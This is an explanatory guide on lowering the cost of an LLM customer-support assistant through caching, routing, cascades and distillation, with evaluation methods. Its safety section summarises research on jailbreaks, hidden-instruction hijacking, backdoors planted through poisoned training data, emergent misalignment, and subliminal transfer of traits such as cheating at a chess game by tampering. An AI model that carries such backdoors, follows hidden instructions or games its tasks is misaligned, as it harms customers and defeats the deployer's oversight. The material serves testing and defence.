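| Cascade with 30% escalation | 6,000,000 calls | 9,000,000 calls | 12,000,000 calls |

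Cheaper teacher answers would hardly help, because the shop would have to recover $29,500 even if they were free. With prefix caching, the answers would cost about $875, and an application that already runs on the teacher may have them in its logs for free. AWS can train a student directly from such logs.

Low traffic can be a bigger problem if the shop runs the student on its own hardware. At an assumed $2 an hour, one graphics processor costs about $1,460 a month however many requests arrive. That is $0.0015 a request at a million requests a month, but $0.0146 at 100,000, which is not much less than the large model costs.

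A long payback period also leaves more time for the alternatives to improve. Anthropic's latest price cut for its Fable models was 20 percent, and a cut of that size would raise the first figure from 2,000,000 calls to about 2,570,000. Prices sometimes rise too, as when Google ended its promotion for Gemini 4 Argon, and the student then pays for itself sooner. New models may be a bigger risk than price cuts. Google Cloud added four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, 2026. If a new small model does the shop's task as well as the student without any training, the student stops saving money.

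A student built on a provider's model also stops being available when the provider retires that model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for most models, which is just long enough for the shop to break even compared with using the cascade. An open-weight student can't be retired by a provider. Either way, the shop should keep the requests, the filtered answers and the test set, so that it can train a replacement or check whether a new model performs well enough without one. Google's Gemini service collects the teacher's answers again for every new training job, while Google's service for open-weight models saves them for the customer.

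### How a student fails

Training a student on one task can make it worse at others. Piskorz and colleagues tested their students on seven unrelated benchmarks before and after training. With a low learning rate, which makes each training update small, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points. With a rate five times as high, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points. Under the forward divergence, the lower rate avoided most of this drop while giving about the same accuracy on the trained task. If the shop's student learned only from questions about returns, delivery and sizes, the shop would still need its fallback for a customer who reports a rash from a shoe's lining.

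The student also copies errors that the filter misses. If the teacher consistently misreads the policy on sale items, the student will learn the same mistake and still pass a test that compares its answers with the teacher's. Only a reviewer who knows the policy can catch the mistake. Thinking Machines cites research from 2023 in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy. A student can also acquire traits of the teacher that no reviewer could see in the training answers.

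Requests change as the shop adds products, payment methods and countries. The student may then answer unfamiliar questions in the same confident style as familiar ones. To detect this, the shop could also send a random 1 percent of requests to the large model and compare the answers, which would cost about $175 a month. It should first measure how often the large model's answers to the same request agree, since those of Wang's teacher model agreed less than three quarters of the time.

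The shop could train its policies into the student and leave them out of the prompt, but with prefix caching this would save only about $250 a month, and every policy change would require retraining. If the policies stay in the prompt, the student receives each change immediately but may not follow it. For example, after training on thousands of answers that give customers 30 days to return shoes, it might still answer 30 days when the policy in the prompt is 14, so the shop should test it after each change.

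If retraining the student costs $10,500, it must handle 2,000,000 calls to recover that cost relative to the cascade, and retraining twice a year would use up a third of the savings. Wang therefore recommends finalizing the instructions on a large model before training a student. An early version of the scheduling software approved only 2 of 49 caregivers, and a one-line change to the prompt raised this to 40. Making the same correction by retraining a student would have taken days or weeks.

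## Combining the methods and checking the result

An application can combine prefix caching, a cascade, a response cache and a student model, but each method reduces how much the others can save. The shop has to decide which to adopt first, and then check that the cheaper system still answers well enough.

### What to adopt first

For most applications, a sensible order is prefix caching, then routing, then a response cache if many requests repeat, then distillation if the task is stable and the volume is high. The table shows the shop at each of these steps. The last row assumes that the student answers every request that the response cache doesn't.

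| Step | Monthly bill | New risk to the answers | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, no caching | $40,000 | | |
| Prefix caching | $17,500 | None | Change a setting |
| Cascade, 30% escalation | $7,000 | Mistakes by the small model | Send everything to the large model |
| Response cache, 20% hits | $5,700 | Answers that don't fit or are out of date | Stop reading from the cache |
| Student model | $1,500, after $31,500 up front | Mistakes that the tests missed | Return to the cascade and write off the training |

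Routing comes before the response cache because a cascade can still catch a weak answer and escalate it. Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma (2026) point out in *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* that a false cache hit gets no such check. In a test they report, using near-identical questions whose underlying facts had changed, the cache returned 22 stored answers at a similarity threshold of 0.98, and all 22 were wrong.

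Distillation comes last because the shop can't recover the training costs. A trained router also has a fixed cost, but usually a smaller one. *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026) describes a router for agents that call tools. The team paid about $2,300 to run eight models on 99,125 example requests. The router saved $3,875 per million requests compared with the most accurate single model, enough to recover the $2,300 after about 600,000 requests. The router needs retraining whenever the set of models changes.

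Some applications have reason to use a different order. A help page whose visitors mostly ask the same dozen questions could start with a response cache of approved answers.

### Why the savings don't add up

On the $40,000 bill, prefix caching alone would save $22,500, the cascade alone $24,000 and the response cache alone $7,900. These savings add up to $54,400, which is more than the whole bill. Together, the methods save $34,300, because each lowers the price of calls that another would have avoided.

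The response cache loses the most value when the methods are combined. It saved $3,400 a month when every request went to the large model at $0.0175. With the cascade in place, each avoided call saves only $0.0070, so the cache saves $1,300 a month. It still gives 4,000 customers a wrong answer each month, so it now breaks even at a cost of about $0.33 per wrong answer, down from $0.85. Once a student model replaces the cascade, the cache saves only $250 a month and breaks even at $0.06 per wrong answer, so the shop should probably remove it. The cache also takes a fifth of the student's requests, which lengthens the student's payback period from six months to seven and a half.

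Even the $1,300 saving may be too high, because it assumes that the requests left over after caching are as easy as the rest. A response cache mostly answers common questions. In the web searches that Cui and colleagues tested, 96 percent of queries with at least 20 equivalents were reusable. If common questions are also easy, the small model could have answered most of them cheaply anyway. If only 10 percent of the shop's cache hits would have escalated, the escalation rate among the remaining requests rises from 30 to 35 percent, the bill is $6,400, and the cache saves only $600. Elbakoury and colleagues report that ignoring this effect understated the remaining model costs by 34 percent on a set of requests built to have easy hits and hard misses. Real traffic may be less extreme, so the shop should measure escalation on its own cache misses.

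Installing a router can also break prefix caching. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching*, a guide to the company's coding tool, warns that some gateways remove the markers that specify what the provider should cache. The requests still succeed, but the provider bills the whole history at full price on every turn. If this happened to all the shop's calls, its cascade would cost $16,000 a month, only slightly less than the $17,500 it paid before adding a router.

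### Switching models during a conversation

Each model has its own prefix cache, so a conversation that moves to another model can't reuse its cached history. This hardly affects single questions, but it matters in long conversations. If a refund dispute has built up 30,000 tokens of history on the large model, the next answer there costs $0.0325. The small model's list prices are a tenth of the large model's, but it has to process the history at the full input price, so its answer costs $0.0168. If its prices were a quarter of the large model's, its answer would cost $0.0419, and switching would lose money. Surcharges for cache writes would add to the cost of switching.

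GitHub's *Getting more from each token* describes how its coding assistant, Copilot, avoids this loss. Copilot chooses a model on the first turn and keeps it until older messages are replaced with a summary. Copilot then chooses again, since the summary resets the cache anyway.

Agarwal and colleagues replayed multi-turn tasks with cache discounts included. They found that keeping the current model for as long as it was likely to be right cost 7.3 percent more than routing on every turn, at similar accuracy. This was probably because an expensive model chosen for one hard turn went on to handle easy ones. Routing only on the first turn saved 19 percent but lost 5.7 percentage points of accuracy.

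A router can instead include the cache in its cost estimate. The router in *MultiTurnRoute* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks how much of the conversation each model has cached and uses that to estimate the cost of the next answer. It matched the strongest model's quality at up to 20.3 percent lower cost than the best competing router. Some of that saving comes from its better use of the conversation's history to predict quality.

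### Cost per accepted result

The model bill leaves out what bad answers cost. A better measure for comparing two systems is

cost per accepted result = (all model calls, including checks and retries + human correction) / answers accepted in the end

Suppose staff correct every wrong answer, at $0.50 each, so that all million requests end with an acceptable answer.

| | Large model, 90% right | Cascade, 88% right | Cascade, 87% right |
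|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | $17,500 | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Human correction | $50,000 | $60,000 | $65,000 |
| Cost per accepted result | $0.0675 | $0.0670 | $0.0720 |

A two-point fall in accuracy uses up nearly all of the cascade's $10,500 saving, and a three-point fall turns it into a loss.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it succeeds. By that measure the cascade looks far better, at $0.0080 compared with $0.0194. The formula suits tasks where software can recognise a failure and try again, such as code with automatic tests. It is less suitable for the shop, because a wrong answer there reaches a customer.

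The total cost of a cascade also includes the cost of checking answers. Elbakoury and colleagues ran a cascade on 1,319 mathematics word problems, with an extra call to the small model to check each answer. The cascade was as accurate as the larger model and 2.19 times cheaper. It would have looked 2.70 times cheaper if the checks had been left out. The larger model got 97.9 percent of all the problems right but only 94.1 percent of those escalated to it, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to how well escalation works.

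### Replaying real requests

The shop can compare the two systems before any customer sees the new one.

1. Decide how large a fall in quality is acceptable, and how many requests are needed to detect it.
2. Draw a random sample of logged requests and run them through both systems. To test a response cache, first fill it with the requests that came before the sample, in their original order.
3. Record the cost of every call, check and retry.
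4. Have graders mark the answers in random order, without knowing which system produced them.
5. Compare the systems request by request.
6. Report the results for each language, customer group and type of request.

Running the old system twice on the same requests gives a baseline, because it shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes such a test.

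Replay works less well for conversations, because the customer's next message was a reply to the old system's answer. So Xue and colleagues also test routers with a simulated user who responds to the chosen model's answers. The shop could do the same, or try the new system on a small share of live conversations.

The breakdown in step 6 matters because an average can hide a complete failure on one kind of question. Elbakoury and colleagues give the example of a cheap model that is right 99 percent of the time overall but wrong on every question about a particular drug interaction. It would pass a test that required 99 percent of the large model's accuracy.

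### How many requests to test

The shop needs to detect a fall from 90 to 88 percent, since that is where the saving runs out. Suppose it gives each system its own sample of requests, accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall. Each system then needs

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.88 × 0.12) / 0.02² ≈ 3,020

requests. The first bracket holds the standard values for a one-sided 5 percent test and 80 percent power, the second adds the variances of the two systems' scores, and 0.02 is the fall to be detected. A common shortcut uses the old system's variance for both and gives about 2,800.

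Running both systems on the same requests needs fewer, because requests that are easy or hard for both no longer add noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired design. If exactly one system is right on 10 percent of requests, the number needed is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.10 − 0.02²) / 0.02² ≈ 1,540

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points to McNemar's test for results from two systems run on the same tasks. The test compares the number of tasks only the old system got right with the number only the new one got right.

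These numbers apply only if the requests are unrelated. The shop learns less from several questions in one conversation than from the same number from different customers. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true margin of error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were unrelated. The shop can avoid this problem by sampling one request per conversation.

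Repeating each request also makes smaller differences detectable. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that randomness in the models' answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points.

Small groups need their own samples. If 5 percent of customers write in Urdu, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 150 of their requests, enough to detect only a fall of about ten points. The shop should draw more requests from groups it is worried about.

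A test with 80 percent power to detect a two-point fall in quality will miss a fall of that size one time in five, so quality may have fallen even if the test finds no significant difference. A stricter rule is to launch only if the confidence interval for the difference rules out a fall larger than the shop will accept.

For rare, serious failures, the shop can use the rule of three, which says that if n trials show no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. The rule comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials when each has probability p of failing, to 5 percent. If the shop sees no dangerous answers in 3,000 trials, it can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 0.1 percent. At a million requests a month, that could still mean 1,000 dangerous answers. Lowering the bound to ten a month would take 300,000 trials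 without a failure, so the shop has to supplement random samples with tests aimed at dangerous requests.

### Can an AI model do the grading?

Marking 1,540 pairs by hand takes about 50 hours at a minute per answer. An AI grader is much cheaper and can be reasonably accurate. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) cites research in which GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80 percent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. AI graders do less well in specialised subjects. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which they agreed with experts only about two thirds of the time.

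Some of the errors are systematic, and these are worse for a comparison than random errors. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* gives rough sizes for three biases.

| Bias | Rough size | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Favouring an answer because of its position | 5–15% | Randomise the order |
| Favouring longer answers | 10–20% | Adjust for length |
| Favouring answers from the same model family | 10–25% | Use a different grader |

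*MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that recent models that handle images as well as text still have all three of these biases, with length a bigger problem than order. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a grader who wrote an answer can also bias it, in either direction. If the shop used its large model as the grader, it might favour the old system, in which that model wrote every answer.

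Known error rates can be corrected for. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, have people label a small set of answers, and use it to estimate how often the grader flags bad answers (the true positive rate, TPR) and good ones (the false positive rate, FPR). The share of answers it flags is then

flagged share = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

Suppose the grader flags 80 percent of bad answers and 5 percent of good ones. When the true failure rate rises from 10 to 12 percent, the flagged share rises only from 12.5 to 14 percent. Detecting this smaller change takes about 6,300 requests per system instead of 3,020. Accounting for uncertainty in the grader's error rates raises the number further.

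The correction fails if the grader's error rates differ between the two systems. If it wrongly flags 7 percent of the small model's good answers because they are shorter, the flagged share rises to 14.3 percent even though quality has not changed. The shop therefore needs people to label answers from both systems. If the grader misses half of all dangerous answers, the upper bound from the rule of three also doubles.

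*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proposes a grader that gives a verdict only when confident enough to keep its errors below a set limit, and refers other cases to a person. This depends on checking the confidence scores against human labels. In a test that Elbakoury and colleagues report, an AI checker accepted answers when it was at least 90 percent confident, but 81 percent of the answers it accepted were wrong. A simple program that compared answers with the source text accepted only 27 percent of them, but all of those were correct. The shop could use such a program to check whether a return deadline matches its policy.

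### After launch

A system that passed its tests can get worse without anyone at the shop changing it. Customers start asking about new products, or a provider changes a model without changing its name. The shop should watch several numbers each week:

- the share of input tokens read from the prefix cache, and the cost per request;
- the escalation rate, overall and by language;
- the response cache's hit rate, along with the share of hits that reviewers find correct;
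- how often customers rephrase a question or ask for a person;
- the share of acceptable answers in a random sample.

*Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching* (2026) recommends using the hit rate together with the share of hits that are correct, since a deployer can measure both without searching the whole store for matches that the cache missed. If the escalation rate rises, the only harm may be wasted money, but if it falls, the small model may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

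Heavy traffic can make a cascade fail suddenly. In a load test that Elbakoury and colleagues describe, when the last model failed, the cascade could return an earlier answer that it had already rejected. The shop should instead show an error message or pass the customer to a person.

The shop should set its rollback rule before launch, when nobody has a saving to defend. For example, it could grade 1,000 random answers a week and return to the large model if fewer than 87 percent are acceptable. If the true rate stays at 90 percent, the chance of a false alarm over a year is about 5 percent. A fall to 85 percent would trigger the rule within a week about 96 percent of the time. A fall to 88 percent would trigger it in only about one week in seven, so the shop should also look at several weeks together. If a dangerous answer is confirmed, the shop should immediately roll back the component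 that produced it.

Each component needs its own off switch, and the large model must have enough capacity for the extra requests it would receive when a component is turned off. Turning off both the cascade and its response cache would more than triple requests to the large model, which could exceed the provider's rate limit. It would also raise the bill by about $390 a day, so turning them off for a week to investigate a problem would cost about $2,700.

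## Safety behaviour when a cheaper model answers

A cheaper model can match the shop's large model on questions about returns and still behave worse when a customer asks for something dangerous or writes in distress. Such messages are rare, so they hardly affect average accuracy.

### Which safeguards carry over

If a customer asks the assistant how to poison someone with a waterproofing spray, two kinds of safeguard could prevent a harmful answer. The model may refuse because its developer trained it to, or a separate filter run by the provider may block the request or the answer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls these model-level and system-level safeguards.

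| Model that answers | Trained refusals | Filters and account checks |
|---|---|---|
| Another provider's model | Whatever its developer trained in | Whatever that provider runs |
| A student on the shop's own server | Those of the student's starting model, as changed by the shop's training | None, unless the shop adds them |

Distillation doesn't copy the teacher's filter to the student model, because the filter is separate software and the student learns only from the teacher's outputs. Any requests the filter blocked during data collection are missing from the student's training examples.

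The shop can run its own filter. Having the small model read every question and answer, at 1,400 tokens per pair, would cost about $700 a month, plus the cost of the filter's instructions and output. That would raise the student's monthly bill of $1,750 by at least 40 percent, so a price comparison should include it.

The same model can also behave differently depending on who runs it. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warns that the developer's paid service may give different results. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 with its developer's filter, then without the filter on another company's servers. The second setup also had reasoning switched off, so any difference in results may not be due to the filter.

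### Does a student inherit refusals?

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training models on Claude's answers without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that such models are "unlikely to retain" safeguards. It doesn't explain why, but the reasoning is probably that distillers collect answers that demonstrate capabilities, so refusals never enter the training data, and that further training weakens any tendency to refuse that the student model already had.

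Anthropic's account supports the claim about capabilities, since the three companies mainly sought reasoning, tool use and coding. But DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, so some of the data it collected was about what a model should say.

It is less clear whether refusals were missing from the data, because Anthropic published no count of them and no tests of the resulting models. Their absence is plausible, since coding questions rarely provoke refusals and a developer who keeps only useful answers will delete any that occur. The shop could make the same mistake when it filters its teacher's answers. But a student model can learn refusals by imitation, as it learns any other text. If the shop keeps 500 good refusals among its 50,000 examples, the student will train on those too.

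Further training can make a model behave worse in some ways while it still refuses most harmful requests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) found that models can become broadly malicious after training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, appeared under a wide range of conditions. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that even training on well-behaved answers can cause misbehaviour in other contexts. However, a speaker in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that a model trained on insecure code still refused most harmful requests.

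Anthropic's claim is right about its filters. Whether a student model keeps trained refusals depends on its starting model and the training examples, both of which the deployer controls.

### What evaluations of Chinese models found

If distillation removed refusals entirely, the accused companies' models should refuse almost nothing. Government evaluators have tested models from two of these companies, DeepSeek in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) and Moonshot in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, is not among the companies Anthropic named. A jailbreak is a request worded to get past a model's refusals.

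| Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | Openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak | Answered 94%, compared with 8% for US models |
| Kimi K3 | Developing software exploits and attacking a simulated company network | Safeguards did not prevent it from trying |
| GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks | Refused most, with or without a public jailbreak |
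| GLM-5.2 | 10 long tasks in developing software exploits | Never refused |
| GLM-5.2 | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |

These results show safeguards that are weaker than those in leading US models, but still present. They can't show that distillation caused the weakness, because that would require comparing the same model trained with and without Claude's answers. In CAISI's comparison with GLM-5.2, the US models had their providers' filters on, so part of the gap may come from filters.

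GLM-5.2 also resisted hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that an agent reads. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. A year earlier, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow hidden instructions as those built on leading US models. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3, a later version, repeatedly ignored instructions. A deployer should therefore test the exact version it plans to use, including updates.

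Chinese evaluators have reported weaknesses too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT, a government research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai) in July 2025 and put nine in its medium-risk category.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. GLM-5.2's results illustrate how this can happen with any model. A test of only single, openly malicious questions would have rated GLM-5.2's cyber safeguards highly and missed its help with long technical tasks.

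Anyone who runs an open-weight model can also modify it to remove its refusals. The shop has no reason to do this, but it should check that a downloaded model is the developer's original and not an altered version.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

A student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, which works as follows:

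1. Instruct the teacher to love cats.
2. Ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. Delete every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Train the student, a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names cats far more often than before, although it was trained only on numbers. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a student trained on a million such lists of numbers named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers. Harmful traits can transfer too. In its summary of the 2025 work, Anthropic reports that a misaligned model's reasoning traces could make a student misaligned even when the traces looked fine.

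The teacher's trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to write. Training the student to reproduce those numbers adjusts the student's parameters. If the student began with the same parameters as the teacher, this adjustment also tends to move it towards the trait. Cloud and colleagues proved a version of this under simplifying assumptions. According to *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

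Later experiments mostly confirm that a shared starting model matters, though some transfer can occur without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. A Llama model trained on the same million lists as the Qwen student named cats in only a few percent of answers, up from none in 1,000. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials on small models and counted how many students developed a stronger preference than every comparison student.

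| Teacher and student (Pythia models) | Students above every comparison student | Median increase among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues trained a student whose standing instructions named it ChatGPT. It answered "wolf" 97.9 percent of the time under those instructions, but only 0.9 percent when the instructions named it Qwen. The effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters instead of the small added set that LoRA uses. However, Tang and colleagues got transfer when training all the parameters, so LoRA isn't necessary.

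More complicated behaviour can also pass from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by tampering with it. A student trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the untrained model. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. Buyers of a model's answers rarely get these probabilities, but in another experiment, written answers to unrelated questions were enough to raise a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3 to 59.8 percent.

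If the shop buys answers from a closed model and trains another developer's open-weight model on them, the risk of subliminal learning is probably low. The risk is higher if the shop adapts an open-weight model to a task and then uses it to train another copy of the original model. In that case, the shop should test the teacher's behaviour as well as the training data.

### Why screening the training data isn't enough

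Screening can miss data with harmful effects even when the teacher and student models are unrelated. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety monitor and still make a small research model misaligned.

The effect of a training example can depend on the rest of the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) mixed clean examples with "poisoned" ones, which come from a source with an unwanted trait. Each poisoned example contained a trigger, such as the name Michael. The poisoned examples had little effect on their own, but when clean examples were added, the student model learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears when the trigger is present.

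| Poisoned examples | Behaviour with the trigger | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 number lists from a teacher told to answer in German | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| 600 outdated bird names | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Answers that cheat the grading of a task | Gives misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |

Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, so longer training doesn't explain the German result. In the cheating experiment, the trigger was an instruction to do whatever passed the grading. Under an ordinary instruction, only 4.5 percent of answers were misaligned, so a normal safety test would have missed the problem.

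In the poisoned lists, the name Michael and the number task always appear together, so training could link German to either one. Clarke and colleagues suggest that it links German mostly to the number task, which makes up much more of the text, and the trait then doesn't show in ordinary conversation. Clean lists contain the same task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. In their simplified model, the share of the teacher's trait that the student shows when the trigger is present is

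L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples give L = 3 percent. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 76 percent, while unrelated examples leave it at 3 percent.

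Experiments broadly match this. Replacing the clean examples in the cheating experiment with mathematics problems lowered the misalignment rate to 6.0 percent. With general instructions it was still 9.7 percent. The formula doesn't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked alone. The language experiments also used only two small models.

A team that trains a student model on answers from two teachers could accidentally create a trigger if one teacher's answers all share a tag or template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such features before mixing the data, though they haven't tested this. After training the student on the full mixture, the team should also test it with prompts that contain each teacher's typical features.

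### When distillation makes a model safer

Distillation can also keep dangerous knowledge from passing to the student. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget a subject, which is called unlearning, but a little further training often brings the knowledge back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found that the knowledge can be much harder to restore in a student trained on such a model's outputs, provided that the student starts from random parameters.

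Researchers trained a small model on English and Korean, then trained it to match a model that had seen only English. The two models' outputs became nearly identical, but the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly. A student with random initial parameters, trained to imitate the same English model, learned Korean about as slowly as that model did. A model can therefore behave well in tests while its parameters still contain knowledge that the tests don't reveal.

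Training from random parameters takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried partly scrambling the original model's parameters and then repairing the damage by distillation. At the strongest setting, this produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. On a larger model and a test of hazardous knowledge, the method resisted relearning better than ordinary unlearning but lowered a general knowledge score by 4.88 percent on average. They suspect the score fell because they used too little training data for the repair.

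The shop won't get this benefit from ordinary distillation, because its student starts from an open-weight model that already contains a lot of information the teacher would refuse to explain. Training the student on answers about shoes doesn't remove that information. A large developer that already plans to distil its own models could add an unlearning step at little extra cost.

### Delicate requests that look easy

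Routers usually choose a model by how likely it is to answer correctly, and a delicate request can look easy by that measure. Suppose a customer writes, "Cancel my order, I won't be around to wear them." The message may be from somebody considering suicide, but the small and large models can both cancel the order, so the large one has no advantage by the router's measure. In a cascade, the small model's answer may get a high confidence score, in which case the request is not passed to the large model.

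Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin tested where five routers sent different kinds of requests, including jailbreak attempts. One router, built on a small language model called BERT, sent all coding and mathematics questions, even easy ones, to the strongest model and sent jailbreak attempts to weaker models. The test shows that this can happen, but not how common it is in products or how routers handle messages from people in distress.

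A weaker model can be safer for some requests. For example, requests flagged by Fable 5.2's safeguards go to an older Claude model, which has less knowledge that would be dangerous to reveal. Someone in distress needs a model that detects the problem and responds well, and deployers can only find out which model does this better by testing both.

The shop can run a safety check before the router and send flagged requests to whichever model did better in its tests, or to a person. If the check flags 1 percent of requests and sends them to the large model, the bill rises by about $105 a month compared with the cascade, plus the cost of the check. If the large model handles messages from people in distress properly 5 percentage points more often, its extra $0.01575 per request is worth paying when a mishandled message costs more than about $0.32, and the actual harm could be far greater.

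The check has to come before the response cache too, since a stored answer can't be adapted to signs of distress. It should run on every message, because an application that chooses a model only on the first turn could keep using the small model after a routine question about a refund turns into something serious.

### Tests for a substitute model

Before a student model, a small model or another provider's model answers customers, the shop should test at least four kinds of behaviour and compare the results with those of the model it replaces.

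| Behaviour | Example request | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | A customer asks how to injure someone with a waterproofing spray | The model gives usable help, at once or after several rephrasings |
| Avoiding needless refusals | "How do I kill the smell in my trainers?" | The model refuses or lectures the customer |
| Advice to people in distress | A customer asking for a refund mentions wanting to die | The model handles only the refund, or gives no route to urgent help or a person |
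| Resisting manipulation | A customer claims to be the manager, or a delivery note contains hidden instructions | The model reveals private data or grants a refund it shouldn't |

A test of whether a model refuses harmful requests should also check whether it answers harmless ones, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise pass. A polite reply to a user in distress can still be a bad one, so someone with relevant training should write the criteria for these replies and grade them.

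The shop should test the complete system, with the same instructions, filters, tools and router that customers will use. It should then test the model without the filters, to learn how much safety depends on them. The test set should include long conversations, tasks with tools and every language that customers use. If 300 requests of one kind produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate for that kind below about 1 percent, but this is little evidence about attacks that nobody thought to include.

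Some of the requests can come from public test sets, such as HarmBench for harmful requests and MASK for lying under pressure. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri uses AI agents to create test situations for another model, and its open-source tool Bloom generates tests for a behaviour the user specifies. Neither includes information about the shop's refund rules or customers, so the shop still has to write some cases itself.

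If the cheaper model fails a test, the shop may be able to fix it with more training. Anthropic had AI agents develop extra training against ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, and this training improved a model's safety scores while preserving its capabilities. The shop could similarly include good refusals and good responses to distress in its student's training data. It should then repeat all the tests, because training that fixes harmful answers can increase needless refusals.

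## Who decides which model answers

The shop can test only the models it expects to use, but someone else may send a customer's message to a different one. The user, the deployer, a gateway operator or the provider can choose the model, each for their own reasons.

| Who chooses | How | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| User | Picks a model or a thinking level from a menu | The balance of quality, speed and tone they prefer |
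| Deployer | Runs a router or a cascade | A lower bill |
| Gateway | Picks a model within limits the customer sets | Customers who want lower bills, and a say in which provider gets the work |
| Provider | Switches models inside its own product | Lower computing costs, or less risk of misuse |

Which model the provider would rather use depends on how it charges. A ChatGPT subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so OpenAI saves money whenever a cheaper model answers. A deployer pays for every token, so the provider takes in more when the deployer uses an expensive model. This may help explain why OpenAI put a router into ChatGPT but let developers who pay by the token pick their own models.

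### OpenAI's router and what replaced it

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a system of several models. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the task needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred, and whether answers were correct. Once a user reached a usage limit, mini versions of the models answered instead.

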